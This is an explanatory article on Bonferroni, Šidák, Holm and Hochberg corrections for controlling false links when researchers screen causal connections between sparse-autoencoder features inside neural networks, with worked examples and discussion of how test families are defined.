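# Bonferroni-type control of false links when screening causal connections between features inside a neural network

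## Internal features, candidate links and how a link is tested

The Bonferroni correction is a statistical rule for testing many hypotheses at once. To keep the probability of making any false claim across m tests to at most α, a researcher holds each test to the stricter level α/m. The rule is useful in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by finding the computations inside it. Researchers in this field look for causal connections between internal parts of a neural network (the model) and draw the ones they find as a graph of nodes and arrows (the network). They may have thousands or millions of possible connections to check, so some will look real by chance. The Bonferroni correction and related methods limit the probability that the finished network contains any such false link. The value of that guarantee depends first on what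 the nodes are and how researchers measure an arrow.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A model computes in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers and carries 768 numbers per token from one layer to the next. A single number, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so the simplest unit to study is hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*). A feature is one such direction, or sometimes one unit, treated as a single variable.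 It has a value on every token, usually zero.

Researchers find these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few learned directions. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z = ReLU(Ex + b), where ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original as x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a learned direction, and each entry of z, called a latent, gives the strength of that direction on the token at hand. Training minimises

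‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many latents at once. Some SAEs drop the second term and simply keep the k largest latents.

The resulting dictionaries are large. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released an SAE for every layer of a Qwen model with 2,048 activations per token. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on any one token. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a total of 425,984 latents for Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 in each of its 26 layers, compared with 239,616 neurons in the same model's feed-forward layers. Training an SAE again from another random seed gives a somewhat different set of latents, so any network of links between features holds for one particular dictionary.

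### Measuring a link

A candidate link is a possible dependence that nobody has tested yet. It runs from a feature to either the model's output or a feature in a later layer. Its direction is known because computation proceeds forward through the layers.

Links to the output are the simpler case. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that fire on only one vocabulary item. When they deleted such features, the model's logit for that item, the raw score from which the model computes the item's probability, fell in 178 of 208 layer conditions. This result remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

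The measure of links between features that takes the least compute is correlation, which needs no intervention. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and computed the correlation of every feature with every feature in the next layer. Features fire so rarely that, even with this much text, 86% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer, which made their correlations harder to estimate. Two features can also fire together because an earlier one drives both. When the team ablated features as a check, correlation was only weakly related to the causal effect.

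Ablation tests the dependence directly. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the value of feature B in the later layer. In a second run, the researcher subtracts feature A's contribution (its value times its direction) from the activations of the earlier layer, lets the later layers run on the result, and reads B again through the SAE for B's layer. The change in B is the effect of A on B for that prompt. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) defines the operation this way. A common variant encodes the activations, sets A to zero and replaces the original activations with the SAE's full reconstruction, which also adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the run. The comparison run then needs the same error, because otherwise a change in B caused by the substitution will look like an effect of A.

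Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated features at a scale close to the one considered here, in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features in one layer, one at a time, and measured every feature in three later layers, which makes about 56 million candidate links. Of these, 1,393,850 passed a cut-off on the size and consistency of the effect across 20 cells. Kendiukhov calls these links significant, but the cut-off does not use a p-value, and it is unknown how many links would have passed by chance alone.

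Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run instead of removing it. Cirillo and colleagues applied it to a sound classifier that labels one recording as rain and another as a vacuum cleaner. When they inserted the output of a single early module from the vacuum-cleaner run into the rain run, the logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, enough to change the label. Patching lets researchers test a more specific question than ablation does, since the two inputs can differ in just one respect. But the result depends on which inputs they choose. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Patching* that different contrasting prompts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits, the interpretability term for the subnetworks behind a behaviour.

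Each patch needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching avoids this with a gradient. If M is the quantity at the far end of the link, a the original activation and a′ its replacement, the estimated effect is

∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature in the model, for a fixed M. This saves an enormous amount of computation for links to the output. It saves less for links between features, because each target feature is a new M and needs its own backward pass, while one ablation run already shows the response of all the targets. The estimate can be wrong because it approximates a curved function with a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear steps in the layers after the patch, so examining only the patched component will miss it. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study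 of an image generator, compared attribution-based predictions with real ablations over 870 ordered pairs of features per graph and found that the rank correlation averaged 0.68 for features in the image stream. That is good enough for choosing which links to test, but rather poor as a replacement for testing them.

### Where chance comes in

Researchers treat a model's forward pass as deterministic, meaning that the same prompt and weights give the same activations, and a repeated ablation gives the same change in B. The effect on one fixed prompt therefore has no sampling error, and a researcher who only wants to know what happened on that prompt needs no p-value.

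Most claims cover more prompts than the researcher has run. "Feature A drives feature B when the model reads news text" covers a vast population of prompts, of which the researcher has run a few hundred. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, explain that a component's effect is exact for a given input, but a researcher can only estimate its average effect over the population, and the estimate depends on which inputs were sampled. They computed exact effects for edges in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With a gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. They also redrew their datasets 100 times and repeated the whole circuit search on each. Averaged over their models and tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either. Wu, Tonin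 and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, call this variation resampling variance.

The uncertainty that a p-value measures therefore comes from the sampling of prompts. The prompt is the unit of data because tokens within one prompt are related. Prompts can be related too, so a hundred prompts from one template may carry much less information than a hundred separate texts. The p-value does not account for other kinds of error, such as the bias of a gradient approximation, which more prompts do not reduce.

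### One link under test

Suppose a researcher draws n prompts at random, ablates feature A on each, and records the change d in feature B. The change is exactly zero on prompts where A was inactive, and most features are inactive on most prompts. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 latents had a nonzero score on a given example. The researcher may therefore sample only prompts on which A fires, but the conclusion then applies only to such prompts.

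The null hypothesis is the statement that the test tries to reject. Here it is that the average of d over the whole population of prompts is zero. The sample average will almost never be exactly zero even if the null hypothesis is true, because B goes up on some prompts and down on others and the sample will not balance them perfectly. The test compares the sample average with the amount of imbalance one would expect:

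t = (mean of d) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of d across the prompts.

With n = 100, a mean change of −0.03 and s = 0.15, the denominator is 0.015 and t is −2.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.048. If the true average were zero, about 48 in every 1,000 samples of this size would give a result at least this far from zero in either direction. The usual convention is to reject the null hypothesis when p is at most 0.05, so the researcher reports a link from A to B. The p-value is not the probability that the link is absent. That probability also depends on how common real links are among the candidates, and they may be very rare in a search through every pair of features.

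A false positive is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means reporting a link that does not exist. Testing at 0.05 gives a 5% chance of this error whenever there is no link. The opposite error is missing a link that does exist, and a test's power is the probability of avoiding it. Power grows with the number of prompts and with the size of the effect relative to its standard deviation. If the true average effect is one fifth of the standard deviation, the test detects it about half the time with 100 prompts, about 80% of the time with 200 and about 98% with 400. An edge like those in the exact measurements of Méloux and colleagues, with a mean twice its standard deviation, can be detected with only a handful of prompts.

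### From one link to a million

Now suppose the earlier and later layers each have 1,000 features. Every pair is a candidate, so there are 1,000,000 candidate links. Testing them all is quite feasible because each ablation run measures the response of all 1,000 later features, and ablating each earlier feature on 100 prompts takes 100,000 runs. The tests produce a million p-values, one for each link.

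If no links existed, testing each of the 1,000,000 candidates at 0.05 would still produce about 50,000 false links. This expected number doesn't depend on whether the tests are independent, because expected counts add either way. If 1,000 links were real and the tests had 80% power, the researcher would report about 800 real links and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than one in sixty reported links would be real. The Bonferroni correction would test each candidate at 0.05/1,000,000, or 0.00000005.

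Whether a million candidate links is a large number depends on the choice of nodes. Each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and one feed-forward layer. Across the whole model, heads can receive input from earlier layers along 9,504 possible edges from other heads and 792 from feed-forward layers, or 10,296 in all. Each head has three inputs, called query, key and value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts these separately, includes the edges into the feed-forward layers and the output, and arrives at 32,491. With individual neurons as nodes, Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts 630 million edges, scores all of them and explicitly treats the task as a problem of large-scale simultaneous testing. Wang worked from the model's weights without running any prompts, so "chance" in that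 study means a random orientation of the weights, a different null hypothesis from the one above.

| Candidate links | Number | Expected false links at 0.05 if none were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, into attention heads | 10,296 | 515 |
| GPT-2 Small, query, key and value inputs separate (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*) | 32,491 | 1,625 |
| Two layers of 1,000 features each | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
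| GPT-2 Small, including neurons (Wang) | 630 million | 31.5 million |
| Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents | 1.07 billion | 54 million |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE features in adjacent layers (Balcells and colleagues) | 6.6 billion | 332 million |

The figure for two dictionaries covers a single pair of layers. The smallest model in the Qwen-Scope release has 28 layers, which form 378 pairs, so there are about 406 billion candidate links between its features.

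## The Bonferroni correction and the guarantee it gives

The level of 0.05 describes the risk of a false link in one test at a time. A researcher who screens a million candidate links needs a second error rate for the whole set of tests, which statisticians call a family. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family. If V is the number of absent links that the researcher reports as real, then

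FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

The FWER rises quickly with the number of tests. Suppose no link exists and the tests are independent, meaning the results of some tests carry no information about the results of the others. Each test at level 0.05 avoids a false rejection with probability 0.95, so the probability of no false rejection in m tests is 0.95^m. The FWER is then 40% for 10 tests and 99.4% for 100.

John Tukey introduced this error rate in 1953 (Gordon, Glazko and colleagues, 2007, *Control of the mean number of false discoveries, Bonferroni and stability*). The correction is based on inequalities that Carlo Emilio Bonferroni published in 1936 and Olive Jean Dunn applied to confidence intervals in 1961.

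### Deriving the bound

Let m be the number of candidate links and m₀ the unknown number of them that are absent. The derivation needs valid p-values, meaning that if a link is absent, the probability that its p-value is at or below any level c is at most c.

Under the Bonferroni correction, the researcher reports link i if its p-value pᵢ is at most α/m. The network therefore contains a false link exactly when at least one absent link has a p-value that small:

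FWER = P(pᵢ ≤ α/m for at least one absent link i).

The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, states that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. The sum counts an outcome twice if two of the events happen together, so it can be too large but never too small. This gives

FWER ≤ Σ P(pᵢ ≤ α/m), summed over the absent links.

Because the p-values are valid, each term in the sum is at most α/m. There are m₀ terms, and m₀ cannot exceed m, so

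FWER ≤ m₀ · α/m ≤ α.

The argument adds probabilities rather than multiplying them, so it does not require the p-values to be independent. Hemerik (2026) gives essentially this proof in *Multiple Testing* and states that the method needs no assumption about how the p-values depend on one another.

The Bonferroni correction does not require independent tests, though many published papers say it does. *The MTHFR C677T polymorphism and protection against Legg-Calvé-Perthes disease in children*, a genetic meta-analysis, applies the correction to five overlapping tests and says that it "assumes independence among tests". *How the Statistical Validation of Functional Connectivity Patterns Can Prevent Erroneous Definition*, which tests links in brain networks, introduces Bonferroni's bound as a result about independent tests. *Statistical inference in ensemble modeling of cellular metabolism* calls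 the correction right only for independent variables. The mistake may come from calculations like the one in its worked example, which multiplies the coverage of two 97.5% intervals to get a joint coverage of 0.975² = 0.951. That multiplication requires independence, but the union bound guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 0.025 − 0.025 = 0.95 without it. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022) correct this "popular belief" in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*.

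Dependence does affect how far the true FWER lies below α. Suppose again that no link exists and α is 0.05. If all million tests were copies of a single test, the FWER would be only 0.00000005, and the correction would be far stricter than necessary. With independent tests, the FWER would be 4.88%. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, construct a case in which it is exactly 5%. They pick one of the m tests at random and give it a p-value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/m, while the other tests get p-values drawn uniformly between 1/m and 1. Each p-value is valid on its own, but exactly one always lies below 1/m, and it lies below α/m with probability α. Therefore, no per-test threshold looser than α/m can keep the FWER at or below α under every form of dependence.

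### Control for any mix of real and absent links

*A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance* (Hochberg, 1988) distinguishes weak from strong control. A method has weak control if its FWER is at most α when every null hypothesis is true, and strong control if its FWER is at most α no matter which null hypotheses are true.

Weak control can fail badly once a single real link exists. Suppose a researcher first tests the hypothesis that there are no links at all, by checking whether the smallest p-value is at most 0.05/1,000,000. If it is, the researcher reports every link with a p-value of 0.05 or less. When no link exists, this procedure reports a false link at most 5% of the time, because the search usually ends at the first check. But one strong link is enough to pass that check, and the researcher then reports about 50,000 false links along with it. Some features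 of a working model almost certainly affect others, so a guarantee that holds only when there are no links is nearly worthless here.

The Bonferroni correction gives strong control. The sum in the derivation includes only the absent links, and the argument holds whichever links those are and however many there are. If 1,000 of the million candidates are real, the other 999,000 each add at most 0.00000005 to the sum, so the FWER is at most 0.04995.

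This guarantee means that, over repeated samples of prompts, at least 95% of the samples would lead to a network without any false link. It does not mean that a network with links in it has a 95% chance of being free of error. Hemerik gives the extreme case in which every null hypothesis is true, so any link a researcher reports is false.

Since expected counts add under any dependence, the correction also limits the expected number of false links:

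E[V] = Σ P(pᵢ ≤ α/m) ≤ m₀ · α/m ≤ α,

where the sum again runs over the absent links. In the running example, the researcher can expect at most 0.05 false links per screen. Roquain (2010), in *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses*, proves this bound first and derives the FWER bound from it, since the probability that a count is at least 1 cannot exceed its expected value.

Gordon and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the expected number of false links directly. They think the correction is considered too strict mainly because people insist on a very small α. A researcher who could accept one expected false link in the whole network would test each candidate at 1/1,000,000, a level 20 times looser than the usual one. This would no longer usefully limit the FWER, but one false link among several hundred real ones may be acceptable.

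### The threshold for a million candidate links

For a million candidates, the Bonferroni level is 5 × 10⁻⁸. In a two-sided test on a normally distributed average, the estimate must then be about 5.45 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 without the correction. With only 100 prompts, the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from few data, so the threshold rises to a t-statistic of about 5.9.

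The researcher can also leave the level at 0.05 and multiply every p-value by m, capping the product at 1. Statisticians call the capped value an adjusted p-value. The earlier link from feature A to feature B had a p-value of 0.048, which becomes 48,000 when multiplied by a million. Its adjusted p-value is therefore 1, and the researcher has no grounds for reporting the link.

Geneticists customarily use the same threshold, 5 × 10⁻⁸, when they test about a million genetic variants for association with a disease. Cinar and Viechtbauer describe this threshold as loosely based on the Bonferroni correction.

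Interpretability researchers have applied the correction to much smaller families of tests. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) searched the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small for heads that check whether a token has appeared before, and tested each head at 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Four heads passed, but further controls showed that one of them was responding to earlier text more generally. The correction could not have caught this error, because the head's response was real and only the interpretation of it was wrong.

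*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) comes closer to correcting over a whole network. It studies neural representations through simplices, which are groups of nodes with links among them, and applies the correction to all candidate simplices of one dimension (roughly, one group size) at a time. With α = 0.01, the probability that a dimension contains any simplex with an irrelevant link is at most 1%. This limit applies to each dimension separately. By the union bound, the risk over five dimensions, for example, is at most 5%. Two less strict corrections led to the same sets of simplices, so the stricter correction excluded no simplices that they kept.

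The levels need not be equal, since the derivation only requires that they add up to α. Suppose attribution patching on a separate set of prompts picks out 10,000 promising candidates. The researcher could test each of these at 0.025/10,000, which lowers the required z-score to about 4.71, and divide the remaining 0.025 equally among the other 990,000, whose required z-score rises only to about 5.57. The researcher must fix this division before looking at the p-values, because otherwise the links that happened to look strong would get the looser level.

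### Šidák's formula

If the tests are independent, the researcher can calculate the FWER exactly. When no link exists and each test has level c, the probability of no false rejection is (1 − c)^m. Setting this equal to 1 − α and solving for c gives Šidák's formula:

c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m).

The FWER is then exactly α if every null hypothesis is true, the tests are independent and each p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If some links are real, the FWER is lower.

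The gain over Bonferroni is very small. For ten tests, the level rises from 0.005 to 0.00512. For a million, it rises from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.13 × 10⁻⁸, and the required z-score falls from 5.451 to 5.447. To use the formula safely, the researcher must know something about how the tests depend on one another. Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that it controls the FWER for two-sided tests on jointly normal statistics, whatever their correlations, but it does not do so under every form of dependence. In the case Lehmann and Romano constructed, Šidák's level gives an FWER of 5.13%, above the 5% target.

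Dunn had earlier spent a long time trying to prove that the confidence intervals for independent variables would also work for dependent ones, according to a recollection quoted in *The conservative Bonferroni correction* (2016). Dunn found no general proof, and then noticed that "the simple Bonferroni intervals were nearly as short".

### Holm's step-down procedure

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to report more links with the same guarantee and no new assumptions. The idea is that once the researcher has rejected some null hypotheses, fewer can remain that are true, so the correction can be milder for the rest. The procedure works as follows:

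1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and begin with the smallest, at position j = 1.
2. Compare the p-value at position j with α/(m − j + 1).
3. If the p-value is at or below this cut-off, report the link, move to the next position and repeat step 2.
4. If the p-value is above the cut-off, or none is left, stop. Report none of the remaining links.

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni level α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on up to the largest, which it compares with α. It therefore reports every link that the Bonferroni correction would report, and sometimes more.

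The proof again uses the union bound. There are m₀ absent links, and each has a p-value at or below α/m₀ with probability at most α/m₀, so with probability at least 1 − α all of their p-values are above α/m₀. Suppose they are. Only real links, at most m − m₀ of them, come before the first absent link that the procedure reaches, so the cut-off there is at most α/m₀. The absent link's p-value is above this cut-off, so the procedure stops without reporting it. The FWER is therefore at most α for any mix of real and absent links and any dependence between the tests. Lehmann and Romano prove that raising even one of Holm's cut-offs would break this guarantee for some form of dependence.

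The table below shows the method applied to five invented p-values with α = 0.05. It also includes Hochberg's procedure, which checks the same cut-offs in the opposite order.

| Link | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm and Hochberg cut-off | Bonferroni | Holm | Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | report | report | report |
| B | 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | – | report | report |
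| C | 0.016 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | – | report | report |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | – | – | report |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | – | – | report |

Holm's procedure stops at link D, whose p-value is above its cut-off. It never considers link E, although 0.045 is below 0.05.

### Hochberg's step-up procedure

Hochberg's procedure instead starts from the largest p-value and moves towards the smaller ones until a p-value is at or below its cut-off. The researcher then reports that link and every link with a smaller p-value. In the table, link E passes immediately, so the researcher reports all five links, including D. Hochberg's procedure always yields at least as many links as Holm's.

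However, Hochberg's procedure is not valid under every form of dependence. His argument relies on a test by R. J. Simes. Simes proved that the test controls its error rate for independent p-values, but he had only simulations for some dependent ones. *On the Simes inequality and its generalization* (2008) describes a broader condition, called positive dependence through stochastic ordering, under which the test is valid. Roughly, a higher value of one test statistic must never make high values of the others less likely.

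Hochberg's procedure can exceed a 5% FWER with just two links, both absent. Suppose that whenever one p-value is at most 0.025, the other is above 0.05, and that whenever one lies between 0.025 and 0.05, so does the other. Each p-value is valid on its own. Hochberg's procedure reports a false link if either p-value is at most 0.025, which has a probability of 5%, or if both lie between 0.025 and 0.05, which adds 2.5%, so its FWER is 7.5%. Holm's procedure reports nothing in the second case, so its FWER stays at 5%. This example is artificial, and Hemerik considers the Simes test usually valid in practice, but a researcher with a million tests between features would find the condition hard to verify.

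### How much the stepwise procedures gain

Holm's procedure improves most on the Bonferroni correction when many null hypotheses are clearly false. In Holm's example of ten independent tests, four have no effect, four have an effect of six standard errors and two have an effect of three. The Bonferroni correction detects both of the three-standard-error effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's procedure does so with probability 0.565. The four large effects are almost certain to pass, and Holm's procedure then compares the next p-value with 0.05/6 instead of 0.05/10.

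Holm's cut-off hardly rises in a large screen with few real links. If 1,000 of a million candidates are real and the researcher has already reported all of them, the next cut-off is 0.05/999,000, or 5.005 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 0.1% above the Bonferroni level. Kendiukhov's screen of Geneformer passed about 2.5% of its 56 million candidates, and even if all of those links were real, Holm's cut-off would rise by less than 3%. Hochberg's procedure uses the same cut-offs and gains just as little. With a million candidates, a link with a p-value of 10⁻⁷, twice the Bonferroni level, passes under either procedure only if at least 500,000 other links pass too.

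Holm's procedure still never reports fewer links than Bonferroni, and sorting a million p-values takes a computer well under a second, so Holm's procedure is the better default for deciding which links to report. The plain correction remains useful for two other purposes. It gives confidence intervals for the sizes of all the effects at once, and Holm notes that the stepwise version cannot make these narrower. It also keeps the expected number of false links at or below α, whereas Holm's procedure can slightly exceed α. With two absent links and independent tests at α = 0.05, for example, the expected number under Holm's procedure is 0.05125.

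## Which tests belong to one family

The Bonferroni correction and Holm's procedure both depend on m, the number of tests in the family, and the researcher has to decide which tests to include. A researcher can treat a million p-values as one family of a million tests or as a thousand families of a thousand tests each. The results can truthfully be called "Bonferroni-corrected" either way, so the label means little unless the researcher also specifies the family.

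*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) tests whether asking a chatbot for one style also changes others. Its results fill 16 matrices of 156 tests each, and it explicitly treats each matrix as one family, so a test passes if its p-value is below 0.05/156, or about 0.00032. Treating all 2,496 tests as a single family would have lowered that threshold to about 0.00002. The chance of at least one false rejection is at most 5% within any one matrix, but across all 16 it would be 56% if no effect were real, the matrices were independent and each used its full 5%.

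### One link, one target or the whole network

In the running example, there are a million candidate links between two layers of 1,000 features each. The table shows what the Bonferroni correction requires for three choices of family.

| Family | Tests per family | Level for each test | Required z-score | Expected false links if none are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 50,000 |
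| All links into one target | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 4.06 | 50 |
| All links in the network | 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 5.45 | 0.05 |

If the family is all links into one target, a researcher who picks a feature B in advance has at least a 95% chance of reporting no false link into B. This guarantee does not cover the whole network. If there are 100 independent targets, each with an FWER of 0.05, and no real links, the chance of at least one false link somewhere is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. That is the same as for 100 independent, uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level.

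Targets in a real model are not independent, because the researcher measures them on the same prompts and often in the same ablation runs. Strong dependence could lower the 99.4% chance of at least one false link towards 5%, but the expected number of targets with a false link would still be five.

### Per-target control in brain networks

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they infer which parts of the brain influence which others. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, built a method around families of one target each. It involves no ablation. The researcher records every node over time and checks whether the past of one node helps to predict the present of another. The measure is conditional mutual information, the amount by which knowing a candidate variable reduces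 uncertainty about the target, given the variables already selected. For each target, the algorithm works in four steps:

1. **Select from the target's own past.** The algorithm finds the past value of the target that is most informative about its present and tests it. If the value is significant, the algorithm keeps it and looks for the next most informative one, stopping when the best remaining candidate fails.
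2. **Select sources.** It repeats the search over the past values of all other nodes, taking into account everything selected so far. A source that merely repeats known information adds nothing, so the algorithm leaves it out.
3. **Prune.** A source selected early may become redundant once others have joined it. The algorithm tests the source that contributes least given the rest, removes it if it is not significant, and continues until the weakest source passes.
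4. **Test the whole set.** An omnibus test checks whether the selected sources together carry information about the target. If they don't, the algorithm discards them all.

With 100 nodes and five possible time lags, each target has 495 candidates in step 2. The best of 495 will look strong by chance even if none is real, so the algorithm compares it with the best of all 495 in shuffled data, a max-statistic method. Novelli and colleagues show that for independent candidates this is equivalent to Šidák's formula. They also calculate that the probability of at least one false source for a target, over all rounds of selection, is approximately the chosen level α. The method therefore controls the family-wise error rate for each target separately.

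To cover the whole network, they suggest a false discovery rate (FDR) correction of the omnibus p-values across targets. This is weaker than controlling the network's FWER, which is how they describe it. An FDR correction limits the expected share of false results among those reported, and it limits the chance of any false result only if no target has a real source. The omnibus test also shuffles only the sources already picked by the search, so its p-value doesn't account for the hundreds of candidates the search passed over. A safer way to control the whole network is to divide α among the targets from the start. With 100 targets at 0.0005 each, the union bound keeps the network's FWER at about 5% or less, although each test then needs more than 2,000 shuffled copies of the data.

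Novelli and colleagues tested the method on simulated random networks of 10 to 100 nodes, with an average of three links into each node and α set to 0.001 per target. With 10,000 time samples, precision (the share of reported links that are real), recall (the share of real links that are reported) and specificity (the share of absent links that are not reported) all averaged above 98%. With 1,000 samples or fewer, recall fell, especially in larger networks, while precision and specificity stayed high. In networks with no links at all, the share of targets with a false source matched the chosen α. The same was true for real brain scans in which each region came from a different person, so that no true link could exist.

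These checks support the guarantee for a single target, but high average specificity and precision do not show that a whole network is free of false links. A simulated network of 100 nodes has about 300 real links and 9,600 absent ones. Specificity of 98% would allow about 190 false links, and precision of 98% would allow about six. If the chance of a false link is limited to 0.001 for each target, the chance of at least one across 100 targets could be as high as 10%.

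The per-target approach finds more real links than a correction across all links, and it lets computers process the targets in parallel. However, the paper acknowledges that the method may drop a fairly strong link because the target's total input is not significant, while keeping a weaker link into another target.

The computational advantage mostly disappears for ablation screens, because each run already covers every target. The search would also be hard to scale to features, since its most general version took up to 6.7 GPU-hours per target for 100 nodes and 10,000 samples. But the gain in power carries over, since a link into one chosen target needs a z-score of 4.06 instead of 5.45.

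### Choices that silently enlarge a family

A researcher who screens features also chooses the layers, the token positions, the type of ablation, the measure of the effect, the prompts and the SAE. Every alternative the researcher tries adds tests to the family, even if the paper reports only one version.

Suppose a researcher runs the million-link screen with three types of ablation, two measures of the effect, five prompt sets and SAEs from four random seeds. That makes 120 versions. If each version tests every link at the level 0.00000005, the expected number of false results rises from 0.05 for one version to 6 for all 120. Treating all 120 million tests as one family would keep the expected number at 0.05, and would raise the required z-score only from 5.45 to 6.25. This correction requires a record of every version that was run.

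Including more pairs of layers can add more tests than any of these. The 6.6 billion candidate links of Balcells and colleagues cover only the 11 pairs of adjacent layers in GPT-2 Small. Allowing links that skip layers would raise the number of pairs to 66 and the number of candidates to about 40 billion.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) limited their family to one layer of GPT-2 Small, with one test per feature. They gave the model 300 sentences in which it had to name the person receiving an object, and looked for features whose activation differed between the 61 failures and the 239 successes. They chose the layer because of earlier research and because its features were well documented, and they averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens. They applied Holm's procedure to all 24,576 features in the layer, and 146 passed. Searching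 all 12 layers would have meant 294,912 tests, and testing each token position separately would have multiplied that by roughly 20.

The choice of prompts still mattered. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi regenerated the prompts with other random seeds, the feature most strongly associated with failure ranked first in only one of five runs. It responds to the word "keys", and the model had failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned keys. Deleting the feature reduced the number of correct answers on those prompts from three to two. Holm's procedure limited the risk of a false association, and this association was probably real, but the procedure did not cover the claims that the feature causes the failures or matters more than the others.

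Researchers have similar freedom when they search for circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task, three from each of five models under each of five conditions. The conditions differed in how common the tokens were. The circuits had different edges, even when only the random draw changed, but edges specific to one condition generally worked in the others. Makou and colleagues also warn that the circuit may depend on whether an activation is replaced with zero, an average or a value from another input. A researcher who reports an edge because it appeared in any of a model's 15 circuits has given it 15 chances to appear.

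The effect on the error rate depends on the rule for combining versions. Suppose a link is absent in all k versions, and the test on each version gives a false positive with probability c.

- If the researcher reports the link when any version detects it, the probability of a false report can be as high as kc.
- If every version must detect it, the probability is at most c, so the extra versions do no harm.
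- If at least half must detect it, the probability is at most 2c. The expected number of false detections is kc, and at least k/2 of them can occur with probability at most kc/(k/2).

Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This protects against false links much better than pooling the edges from all runs, although their edges have no p-values, so c is unknown.

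### The case for and against one network-wide family

Some claims depend on the entire network, such as the claim that information reaches the output by only one route or that the features form separate modules. A single false link can undermine either claim. Novelli and colleagues cite a conclusion from research on brain networks that avoiding false links is at least twice as important as finding real ones when estimating properties such as modularity. False links tend to run between modules, where they distort the structure most.

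Network-wide control also protects a researcher who picks out interesting links afterwards. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, ablated 120 features of Geneformer, reported 52,116 links to features in later layers, and highlighted a few that make biological sense, such as a chain from DNA damage to the arrest of cell division. Network-wide control at 5% would give a probability of at least 95% that none of the reported links is false, so the same guarantee would cover any subset of them, however the researcher chose it. Per-target control doesn't give this protection, because the researcher may highlight the targets that received false links. Moghadasi and Ghaderi preferred Holm's procedure to an FDR correction for a similar reason, since they planned to interpret each significant feature by hand.

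Many questions, however, concern only one target. If a researcher decides in advance to study what drives a single feature, false links into the other 999 features cannot make the answer wrong. Adding those tests to the family would only make the threshold stricter, so the researcher would miss more real links.

Irrelevant tests can also remove the advantage of Holm's procedure over Bonferroni. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) compares corrections for experiments that companies run on their products. When the family contained only the metrics that defined success, the approval rate for product changes was 23.1% under Bonferroni and about 4.5 percentage points higher under Holm's procedure and a related one. With a less carefully chosen family, Holm and Bonferroni were nearly equivalent. A gain this large would not carry over to a screen with a million tests and few real links.

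Critics of very large families can also object that they have no natural boundary. The reasoning that groups all links in one model could also group all models in a paper, or all papers on the subject. With larger families, someone who screens ten layers also needs stronger evidence for the same link than someone who screens two. This is fair if the paper presents the ten layers as a single result, because screening more layers creates more chances to report something false, though it can seem to penalize thorough work.

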